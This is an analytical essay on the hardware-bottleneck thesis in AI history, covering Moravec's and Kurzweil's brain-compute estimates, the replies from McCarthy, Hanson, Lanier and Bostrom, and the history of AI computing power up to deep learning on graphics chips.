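# Did deep learning prove that AI had been waiting for faster computers?

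## What Moravec and Kurzweil claimed

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case that artificial intelligence (AI) was waiting for faster computers. Moravec, a roboticist, worked on machine vision at Stanford and then Carnegie Mellon. Kurzweil, an American inventor, worked on speech recognition and became a widely read writer on the future of technology. Around 2000, both men estimated how much calculation a human brain does and projected that a thousand dollars would buy that much in the 2020s.

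Moravec and Kurzweil both held the hardware-bottleneck thesis, that AI was limited mainly by computing power and that the software would follow once computers were fast enough. Many AI researchers believed instead that the field lacked ideas, in which case faster computers would only run the wrong programs faster. Moravec and his doctoral adviser took opposing sides in a 1976 exchange.

### The 1976 essay and McCarthy's reply

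In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) put the gap between the computers of AI laboratories and the human nervous system at a factor of about a million. He based this estimate on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye's signal to the brain as a million-point picture, renewed ten times a second. He supposed that the visual cortex is thick enough to apply about a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, one after another. That makes 10,000 passes over a million-point picture every second. The PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories of the 1970s, needed about 160 seconds for a single pass, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this figure by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

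A separate calculation from information theory gave a result close to the first figure. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain generates up to 40 trillion bits a second, compared with an extreme upper bound of 27 million for the PDP-10.

Moravec compared the state of AI to the early history of flight. An aircraft is extremely hard to build without enough power for its weight. With a strong engine, people can get even a bad aeroplane into the air and learn aerodynamics from it. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He argued that AI researchers were spending their careers looking for efficient methods that might not exist, because their computers were too weak to run the inefficient methods that were already available. He also blamed a kind of snobbery among leading figures, who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with researchers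 discovering the laws of intelligence first and building machines afterwards.

He also predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain.

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976), dated 29 May. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase Moravec wanted.

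McCarthy objected most sharply to Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which he called "simply false." He argued that if such a method existed, somebody could run it slowly on a single photograph and show the result. By Moravec's own numbers, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one still picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or roughly a night.

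The argument is good, because a slow computer delays an answer without making it impossible. It counts against the claim that researchers already had the methods. It is much weaker against another claim in Moravec's essay, that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and so find better ones. A researcher who waits two days for each trial will not try many schemes, and McCarthy's concession about the shortest path allows for this.

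### The retina estimate

The date in the essay passed without a thinking machine. Two decades later Moravec was still confident of the principle. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his forthcoming book, that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power".

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation behind this in full. He measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that do a similar job, so it offered a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions:

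- The human retina reports about a million edges and movements for each image.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, hence 100 million instructions for the image.
- The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching it would therefore take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

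Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, which assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful calculation as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume therefore gives a million MIPS, which is a hundred times less and close to his 1976 answer.

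By contrast, Moravec's assumption of very efficient software lowers his hardware estimate. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure is for programs that reproduce what assemblies of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. Nobody had yet written such programs for anything beyond the first stages of vision.

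Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction independently, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

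Moravec predicted that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030. He based the date on when that much power would cost about $1,000, rather than on when a fast enough machine would exist. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already did a few million MIPS, but nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful. Personal computers in 1997 offered a little over 100 MIPS, so computing power per dollar had to grow by a factor of a million, or twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, the pace of the late 1990s, or until 2027 at one every eighteen months, the pace of the 1980s.

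Moravec expected faster computers to change how software was made. The best programs at 1 MIPS were finely crafted by hand, but a program at 100 MIPS weighs so many possibilities, with so many adjustable settings, that a learning procedure can choose those settings better than a programmer can. Programs that read printed text had already changed in this way. At around 10 MIPS, their makers built detectors for the parts of letters by hand, and past 100 MIPS, trainable programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Many veteran researchers still scoffed and said human-level AI was centuries away. Moravec replied that the field's poor record proved little, because AI programs had run on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990.

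Moravec later grew more cautious. By 2009 he expected to need another 20 or 30 years because he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990, according to Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. Grace knew of no evidence of a slowdown and found that hardware prices in 2015 were in line with Moravec's earlier curve.

### Kurzweil's estimate

Kurzweil counted connections, where Moravec had compared functions. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied three factors: 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations a second in each connection. The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. (Elsewhere in the same essay he has personal computers reaching the brain's capacity around 2020.)

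His figure is 200 times Moravec's, yet the two dates are only a few years apart. When computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the size of the brain costs fewer than seven years. Kurzweil made this point himself and could afford to be relaxed about the neuroscience. The price trend was another matter, and there he went further than Moravec. He plotted 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had itself shrunk, from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. The formula he fitted to them is

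calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula is a double exponential, so the growth rate itself increases over time. It gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for 2000 and passes 2 × 10^16 during 2023. His projection also assumed chips specialised for neural calculation that were at least a hundred times cheaper per operation than ordinary processors. He estimated that this assumption made the projected date about six years earlier.

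Sceptics challenged the projected growth in computing power. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) republishes a 2005 review of Kurzweil that treats Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to his whole argument. Kurzweil, however, already expected Moore's Law to expire by 2019 and another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

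Kurzweil was more guarded about software than his reputation suggests. He called powerful enough hardware necessary but not sufficient. He found it most compelling to scan the brain in fine detail and copy its design. He also expected that by the 2010s computers would read and understand documents on their own, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. AI developers did not copy a scanned brain, and got much further by training models on text, which is something like the reading he described.

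### Neural networks and how to measure them

Neural networks brought the old argument back. A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative values into zero. The weights, together with a few similar settings, are the network's parameters. A large network has billions of them, far too many to choose by hand.

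Training sets a network's parameters. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to find which way to move each parameter to shrink the error. This backward calculation is called backpropagation. The program then moves each parameter slightly in that direction, a step called gradient descent, and goes on to the next example. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. A network's architecture is the layout of its units and connections.

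Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting how a text continues. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers measure the amount of training text in tokens.

Compute is the amount of calculation a program uses or has available. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal places. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, as MIPS did for Moravec, while total FLOP measures the size of a job. A machine that does 10^14 FLOP per second does nearly 10^19 FLOP in a day. A standard network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters needs around two billion FLOP to process one token. Inference compute is the calculation used each time somebody runs a finished model. Training compute is the total used to produce the model,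 and it is usually far larger than the compute for any single use.

Instructions and FLOP are different measures of computing, but on real machines they rise roughly together. Grace used an empirical conversion to turn Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, and took Kurzweil's later figure of 10^16 calculations a second as about 10^16 FLOP per second. At 2015 prices, she estimated that renting enough computing power to match the brain would cost about $3 an hour by Moravec's figure and about $1,000 an hour by Kurzweil's. If Moravec was right about the brain, and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

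### Deep learning from 2012 to late 2026

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two graphics chips and won the ImageNet photo-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. A year later researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models have since used.

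OpenAI then built a series of such models: GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, compared them in an early 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He said that GPT-2 struggled with primary-school arithmetic, GPT-3.5 could do most of it, and GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate courses in mathematics and science. The models differed most, he said, in their amounts of compute and training data. GPT-4 still struggled with International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported scores at the gold-medal level.

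By late 2026 people in the industry were using Kurzweil's vocabulary. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported in November that Silicon Valley's leaders saw a turning point at which AI drives change too fast for people to keep up with. The same month Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought AI well beyond human ability might arrive as soon as 2027. Quiggin had just described superhuman AI, like fusion power, as always twenty years away. Kurzweil still predicted human-level AI for 2029, as he had in 1999, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

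In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson counted Kurzweil among the very few who had foreseen the rise of neural networks that began around 2012. Aaronson had not believed him at the time, because no sound method seemed able to produce forecasts as exact as a singularity around 2045. Kurzweil could have been right about the outcome for poor reasons, so the history since 2012 does not by itself show how good his argument was.

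The thesis is hard to dismiss because the ideas behind deep learning are old. Aaronson said in his talk that people would have laughed at anyone who claimed in 1999 that the ideas for a machine that converses in English already existed, and were basically neural networks, backpropagation and gradient descent. He allowed one small exception, the transformer, and guessed that it only saved a few years of scaling up. He also cited Sutskever's view that the builders had needed a massive investment in computing power, as Moravec would have expected, an equally massive investment in training data, and faith that both would pay off.

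## Three things the thesis could mean

People who claim that AI was waiting for faster computers may mean any of three things:

- Necessary: below some level of compute, no feasible program reaches human-level ability.
- Sufficient: once computers reach that level, the software arrives soon and without a separate breakthrough.
- Binding: at a given time, more compute would speed progress more than the same money spent on ideas or data.

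It is easy to slide from one reading to another, and evidence for one may be no evidence at all for the others.

The necessary reading depends on the word "feasible", which here means that people could find and write the program. Moravec conceded in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that very abstract programs with humanlike intelligence might be possible on the computers of the day, but he thought devising them might be superhumanly difficult. McCarthy had rejected even the necessary reading in his 1976 reply.

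The sufficient reading needs a time limit, because otherwise its defenders can always say the software is still on its way. Kurzweil's dates for affordable brain-level hardware and for human-level AI are about six years apart, so ten years after AI researchers can afford the machines seems a fair limit. A separate breakthrough is a new idea that faster machines and ordinary engineering would not have produced.

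The binding reading always needs a date, because the main constraint can change. Moravec's *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) gives the example of computer buyers deciding whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. The first Macintosh, in 1984, ran at half a MIPS with an eighth of a megabyte of memory. It seemed very fast but could run only small programs, so its owner would have done best to buy memory. The last Macintosh with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow, so by then speed was the better purchase.

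### Performance as a function of compute, algorithms and data

Write P for the performance of the best system that people can build, and C, A and D for the compute, the quality of the algorithms and the data that go into it:

P = F(C, A, D)

More of any input never lowers P. Let H be human-level performance. On the necessary reading, P stays below H whenever C is below some threshold C*, whatever algorithms and data people could feasibly obtain. On the binding reading, an extra dollar spent on C raises P more than an extra dollar spent on A or D. On the sufficient reading, once C passes C*, ordinary work brings A and D up to the required level within a decade. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked for a similar formula, a "production function" giving the rate of successful trials from machine speed and the number of researchers.

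Much depends on the shape of F. Suppose, in invented units, that 10 each of compute, algorithms and data is enough for a human-level system, and that the field now has 2 of compute, 5 of algorithms and 8 of data. If the inputs cannot replace one another, P is the smallest of the three numbers, because the scarcest input limits the result, just as a baker short of flour gains nothing from extra yeast. If they can, P might be the product of the three.

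| Compute, algorithms, data | Scarcest input caps the result (human level = 10) | Inputs substitute (human level = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 (starting point) | 2 | 80 |
| 4, 5, 8 (compute doubled) | 4 | 160 |
| 2, 10, 8 (algorithms doubled) | 2 | 160 |
| 10, 5, 8 (compute raised to 10) | 5 | 400 |
| 25, 5, 8 (compute raised to 25) | 5 | 1,000 |

When the scarcest input caps the result, only compute is worth buying at first. Once compute reaches 5 units, the algorithms become the limit and more chips don't help. When the inputs can substitute for one another, doubling any of them doubles the score, so the binding constraint is whichever input is cheapest to double. Enough compute then makes up for mediocre algorithms.

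Substitution also makes a hardware threshold harder to establish. With 2 units of compute, algorithms and data would have to multiply to 500. If the best algorithms people could find rate 20 and the best data 10, they multiply to only 200, and the system needs at least 5 units of compute. If someone could improve the algorithms to 50, 2 units would be enough.

Brain simulation offers a real trade between computing power and understanding. Copying the brain neuron by neuron takes an enormous computer but doesn't require knowing what any group of neurons is for, while replacing each cluster of a thousand neurons with an efficient routine takes far less compute and far more understanding. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that the neuron-by-neuron copy would need about 10^17 operations a second and used Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the efficient version, so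 the added understanding reduces the hardware needed by a factor of a thousand. He also noted that if people can learn to write the efficient routines only by first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction comes too late to help them build it.

The invented numbers also show that the readings are independent. Suppose the scarcest input caps the result, so human-level AI needs 10 units of compute. With 5 units of compute, 3 of algorithms and 8 of data, faster computers are necessary for human-level AI, but compute isn't binding, because only better algorithms would improve the result. With 2 units of compute, 5 of algorithms and 8 of data, compute is binding but not sufficient, because more of it could raise the result only to 5. Compute can also be binding without being necessary. If the inputs can substitute for one another, a brilliant program might achieve human-level AI on existing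 machines, but buying chips may cost less than searching for that program.

Someone who wants to get from "binding" to "sufficient" has to add Moravec's claim of 1976, that faster machines help researchers find better algorithms.

### Moravec and the pacing factor

By the late 1990s Moravec's position was closest to the binding reading. When Hanson pressed him in March 1998 on how directly AI depended on computer power, he answered that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI." In the same reply he granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme scenarios, such as a few researchers being given 100 teraops overnight. That is 10^14 operations a second, his figure for the human brain. He evidently did not think that a few people with that much hardware would quickly produce a mind.

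Four days later he sent Hanson a small numerical model. It has 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and each using a 100-MIPS workstation that costs another $100,000 a year. It assumes that human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The workstations reach the required power in year 20. If the funders dismiss half the researchers and double the computing of the rest, the date moves to year 19. If they dismiss seven-eighths, it moves to year 17. If they keep only ten people, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, it moves to year 14.

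All these dates assume that the remaining staff make the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec doubted that ten people could, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." His model is a version of the capped case, in which AI arrives only when both the hardware and the discoveries are ready. Hardware determines the date for the full staff of 1,000 because Moravec assumed that they would make the discoveries within 20 years. He had no separate estimate of how long the discoveries would take, and a sceptic who assumed 60 years could use the same model to conclude that the discoveries determine the date.

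Doubling each researcher's computing power brings AI only one year closer, so compute sets the pace, yet money can do little to speed it up. Moravec accepted this. When David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody should spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI, Moravec replied that money bought only linear increases in computing, which grew exponentially with time. He preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". The pacing factor in his sense is therefore the thing whose growth sets the speed of the field. This differs slightly from the binding constraint, because the best use of an extra dollar also depends on prices.

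Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, raised a more basic objection in the same exchange. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and little came of it. Speed was "just one necessary condition", he wrote, and the other was the proper structure of an intelligent machine. Moravec repeated in reply that processing power was the pacing factor, this time for the research robots around him. They could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by 1998 they were driving across the country. That fits the binding reading, but the robots' programs also changed over those years, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the new programs from that of the faster processors.

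He also asked Duch whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, while he estimated that AI's computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. This is a fair argument that better hardware was necessary. But a similar comparison suggests that it wasn't sufficient, because whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people do and lack human-level language and abstract understanding. Bostrom made this point himself and concluded that a large cortex is apparently not enough, although he suspected that the missing ingredient might be quite simple.

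Moravec came closest to the sufficient reading in 2000, when he wrote that "no great intellectual leaps should be required" because trial and error would work where insight failed. His model was evolution, which he had told Hanson needed at most about 10^18 survival experiments to produce human intelligence. Even at a billion experiments a second, a laboratory would need about thirty years to run that many. Moravec was counting on engineers to take bigger steps than evolution, look to biology for answers, and build on their earlier work. He also expected most of the work to come from a large commercial robot industry, which did not yet exist, and he said that full intelligence would take terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as teraops. So he thought the software would follow the hardware, but only after decades of work by an industry.

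### Lanier's charge and Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in September 2000, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked the reading that faster computers would be sufficient for AI. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people did not seem to write much better software as computers got much faster. He did not dismiss the idea that a computer a million times faster than his own might do whatever a brain does.

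Lanier's favourite example was his laptop. Ten years earlier, a program had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was faster in every respect but took all night. Lanier blamed this partly on mathematics, because a problem twice as large usually takes far more than twice as long to solve. He also blamed uneven growth, since disks had grown faster than the connections that read them. This is the capped case again, within a single machine. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts do not quite fit together, and hurried programmers make this worse. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which amounts to denying that hardware would be sufficient.

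Lanier considered one way around the problem and rejected it. Some of his colleagues imagined that Moore's Law might let a neural network on an ordinary operating system grow so large and fast that it would have an insight and rewrite the operating system. Lanier objected that the parts of a complicated system that can change quickly cannot change very much, just as germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. This objection rests on analogy, and it has proved a poor guide to what large neural networks could learn. His view that AI needed further intellectual achievements is harder to judge, because networks grew during the same years that researchers improved their designs.

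Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that programs responded slowly because users kept asking for more functions, and that anyone who doubted the progress should try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He used speech recognition as a measure. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words, followed continuous speech and needed five minutes. The improvement is impressive, but it does not answer Lanier, because computers had also become vastly faster and the comparison does not separate the effect of more compute from that of any better algorithms.

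Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over twenty years at those rates, hardware would become about a million times better and programmers about ten times more productive. If the scarcest input limits the result, that input will eventually be software.

Kurzweil still proposed to copy the brain. He described it as several hundred specialised regions and thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all of them within thirty years. As evidence, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the result to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's initial design cannot be extremely complicated, because the genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information once the repetitions are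 removed, which he said was less than Microsoft Word. Most of the brain's detail must then come from growth and experience. This is a good reason to think that people need not write an enormous program by hand, but a weaker reason to think they will find the right program soon, since even a short one can be very hard to discover.

Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in his 2001 essay and again in his answer to Lanier. He made a separate forecast for the software, based on the progress of brain science. Because his hardware and software forecasts gave similar dates, his position is easy to mistake for the view that hardware alone would be enough.

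### Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?"

Nick Bostrom, then an early-career philosopher, held a position between Moravec's and Kurzweil's. He assumed the necessary reading. He wrote that the AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s could not possibly have succeeded, because human-like performance seemed to need at least 10^14 operations a second and their machines did about 10^6. He also accepted the binding reading for that period, blaming the field's stagnation on weak hardware, and concluded that this obstacle would soon be gone.

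Showing that the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for human-level AI does not show what was holding up research at the time. Computers a hundred million times too slow for that goal may still have been fast enough for the next useful step towards it, in which case researchers could have been stuck because they lacked ideas.

Bostrom did not think hardware would be enough. He expected supercomputers to reach the required power between 2004 and 2008 on Moravec's estimate, or between 2015 and 2024 if programmers had to simulate every neuron. But people would also need to know the brain's learning rules and initial structure, and he made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He thought the cameras and microphones already available could easily provide sensory input.

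Bostrom also doubted backpropagation. He wrote that it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, so he looked to other learning rules, some still undiscovered. Researchers later used backpropagation to train networks with billions of parameters. Bostrom was probably right that AI needed more than hardware, but he thought a suitable learning rule was still missing when backpropagation was already available.

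In an October 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, exceeding Moravec's estimate for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a March 2008 postscript he reported that there was still none. He added that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability at less than 50 per cent.

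### What would refute each reading

One program with human-level ability on a machine below the threshold would refute the reading that faster computers were necessary. A narrower version of that reading is easier to test, by choosing a task on which a modern system matches people and seeing whether somebody can write a program that does it equally well on an old computer. Such a program would show that the task had never needed the newer hardware. Failure to write one would be much weaker evidence that it did, since a better programmer might still manage it.

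The sufficient reading fails if AI researchers have the required compute for ten years and human-level AI does not appear. It also fails if human-level AI appears but depended on an idea or data that faster machines would not have brought about. Blue Gene/L did not settle the matter in 2005, because Bostrom had allowed up to another decade before researchers in general AI could use machines of that power, and his upper estimate for the brain was a thousand times Moravec's. The threshold has to stay fixed, because raising it each time computers pass it would make the sufficient reading impossible to refute.

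The ideal test of the binding reading would compare two research groups with equal budgets, one of which spends an extra million dollars on compute while the other spends it on ideas or data. If the second group makes faster progress, compute was not binding. Historians have only rougher evidence, such as years in which researchers got much faster machines but barely better results, or a new method that achieved more on the same machines than a costly upgrade did. Either would count against the binding reading only for that period and kind of problem, since compute may have been binding for robot vision in 1995 but not for machine translation in 1965.

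## When slow computers held AI back, 1960 to 2012

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec based his claim about the pacing factor on the machines that AI researchers had used. He wrote in 1998 that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. He thought the field "marked time" for those thirty years because its programs got no faster.

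In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS and cost about as much as a 1990s supercomputer. In the 1960s funders paid for medium-sized machines that cost a few million dollars each and were about as fast. Support fell after the Vietnam War, and laboratories spent nearly all of the 1970s on the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Stanford got a 1.5-MIPS machine late in the decade, but only as a gift from the manufacturer. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax for $100,000, and a few years later researchers began to get their own Sun-3 workstations for about $10,000. Both ran at about 1 MIPS, as did a $1,000 home computer by 1990.

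AI researchers had therefore used thirty years of hardware progress to get cheaper computers and more of them, with almost no gain in speed. Moravec attributed this mainly to lack of money, and partly to a lingering opinion that the early computers should have been powerful enough. After 1990 researchers no longer needed cheaper machines, and the power available to a single program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

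Results improved at the same time. Moravec drew a rough scale from computer vision, in which a program can follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch at 10, as in cruise missiles, and a road at 100, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did on long trips. Programs that read printed text improved over the same range of speeds. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon group under Raj Reddy demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words of continuous speech from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

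EQP is good evidence for Moravec because its running time is known. It needed five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so the same run would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS. Vision is a similar case. By the late 1990s, programs could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A 10,000-MIPS machine would need less than four seconds. The method worked but was too slow to use, which made it the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had demanded in 1976.

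Sphinx II is harder to interpret because computing power, method and data all improved together, and nobody can tell from this one system how much each contributed. Its word detectors came from a statistical learning procedure that processed hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

Researchers invented backpropagation, the central algorithm of deep learning, during the thirty years when their machines stayed at 1 MIPS. In their lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues list several inventions of it, from a linear version in 1969 to three separate versions in the mid-1980s. But researchers could not find out how well it would work on a large network. Moravec's history is therefore clearer evidence that slow computers delayed the testing of ideas than that they delayed invention.

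### The median machine or the largest

In his 1998 commentary, Hanson asked whose computer Moravec meant by his figure of 1 MIPS. If progress depended on the median researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and dismissing everyone else. If it depended on the largest machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to say how large that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some researchers had been using Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

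Moravec answered that AI could never afford a supercomputer. Even pooled, the few millions the field received over several decades would not have bought a serious one, let alone paid for its upkeep. Most supercomputers were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, and even the weather service had to use cheaper machines. Robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision, but they usually needed about five years to get the hardware and its programming tools working. By then, ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

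Moravec counted the Connection Machine among these failures. Its second model, the CM-2, was a grid of tiny processors, and a handful of AI laboratories had received versions with 4,096 of them. During a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer, he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a CM-2. The program had to line up two separate grids repeatedly, and the processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. Two workstations would have been cheaper and far more convenient, and he said other users had found the same.

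Danny Hillis, who invented the machine and co-founded Thinking Machines, later gave a different reason for its failure at neural networks. In a 2016 recording, Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he recalled that people had tried neural networks on it but that it was "thousands of times too slow". He thought the algorithms were much the same as those behind Google DeepMind's later systems, and that he had been off by a factor of "a thousand, maybe a million". These figures are recollections rather than measurements, but both men agreed that the most impressive computer in AI laboratories had been little use for the work they cared about.

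This largely answers Hanson's objection about the Connection Machine, but Moravec also admitted that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays. That weakens the 1-MIPS figure, because a patient researcher could sometimes train a program with dozens of times the usual computing power, although nobody could control a moving robot that way.

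The two men also argued about whether concentrating the money would have helped. Moravec calculated that taking the equipment from 99 per cent of AI sites and giving it to the rest would have raised each remaining site's computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political damage would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, concentration would still have helped, because a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers would leave each with ten times as much as before.

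Moravec's cost model puts a number on this trade. If the funders dismiss some of the 1,000 researchers and give each of the others k times as much computing power, the hardware is ready in year

20 − log₂ k

With ten researchers, each having a hundred times the computing power, the result is 13.4 years, which Moravec rounded up to 14. He kept only the hardware budget constant. Spending the saved salaries on computers too would bring these dates forward by a year at most. The funders would save about six years but lose 990 researchers, and Moravec doubted that the remaining ten could make all the discoveries.

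Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

Since then a few companies have amassed more computing power than AI laboratories could afford in 1998. In an early case at Google, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network on frames from YouTube videos. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they complained that researchers usually shrank their networks and datasets to finish training in a practical time, and that this undermined the learning of complex features. The cluster had 16,000 processor cores, according to Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. That is 4,000 times as many as a four-core desktop computer has, an increase that would take twelve years at Moravec's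 rate of one doubling a year. The largest language models have since come from a handful of companies with far more computing power than any university department.

This history suggests that record results depend on the largest machine rather than the median one. It does not test the riskier part of Moravec's model, in which a few researchers have to make all the discoveries themselves, because the companies raised total spending instead of dividing up a fixed budget, and they hired many people. They could also use ideas published by researchers elsewhere, who had often worked on ordinary computers. Moravec had told Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers much more power, and that this would speed up the work, though not in proportion. He was right about who would pay. But he had also thought that a crash programme would cost at least hundreds of millions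 of dollars, and that too few people believed AI would repay it. Somebody had to get striking results on cheap hardware before enough people would believe that.

### Old networks on graphics chips

The cheap hardware was developed for video games. In the 1998 commentary, a systems architect named Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialised chips might make human-level hardware affordable sooner than Moravec expected. Moravec agreed that such chips were sometimes worthwhile and mentioned the graphics hardware then appearing in PCs, but he did not count it as an AI example and thought the advantage might not last. He also expected more specialised learning methods to work much better than neural networks in robots. He had argued for decades that faster computers would make existing methods work, but he did not identify the combination that succeeded, which was neural networks running on graphics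 chips.

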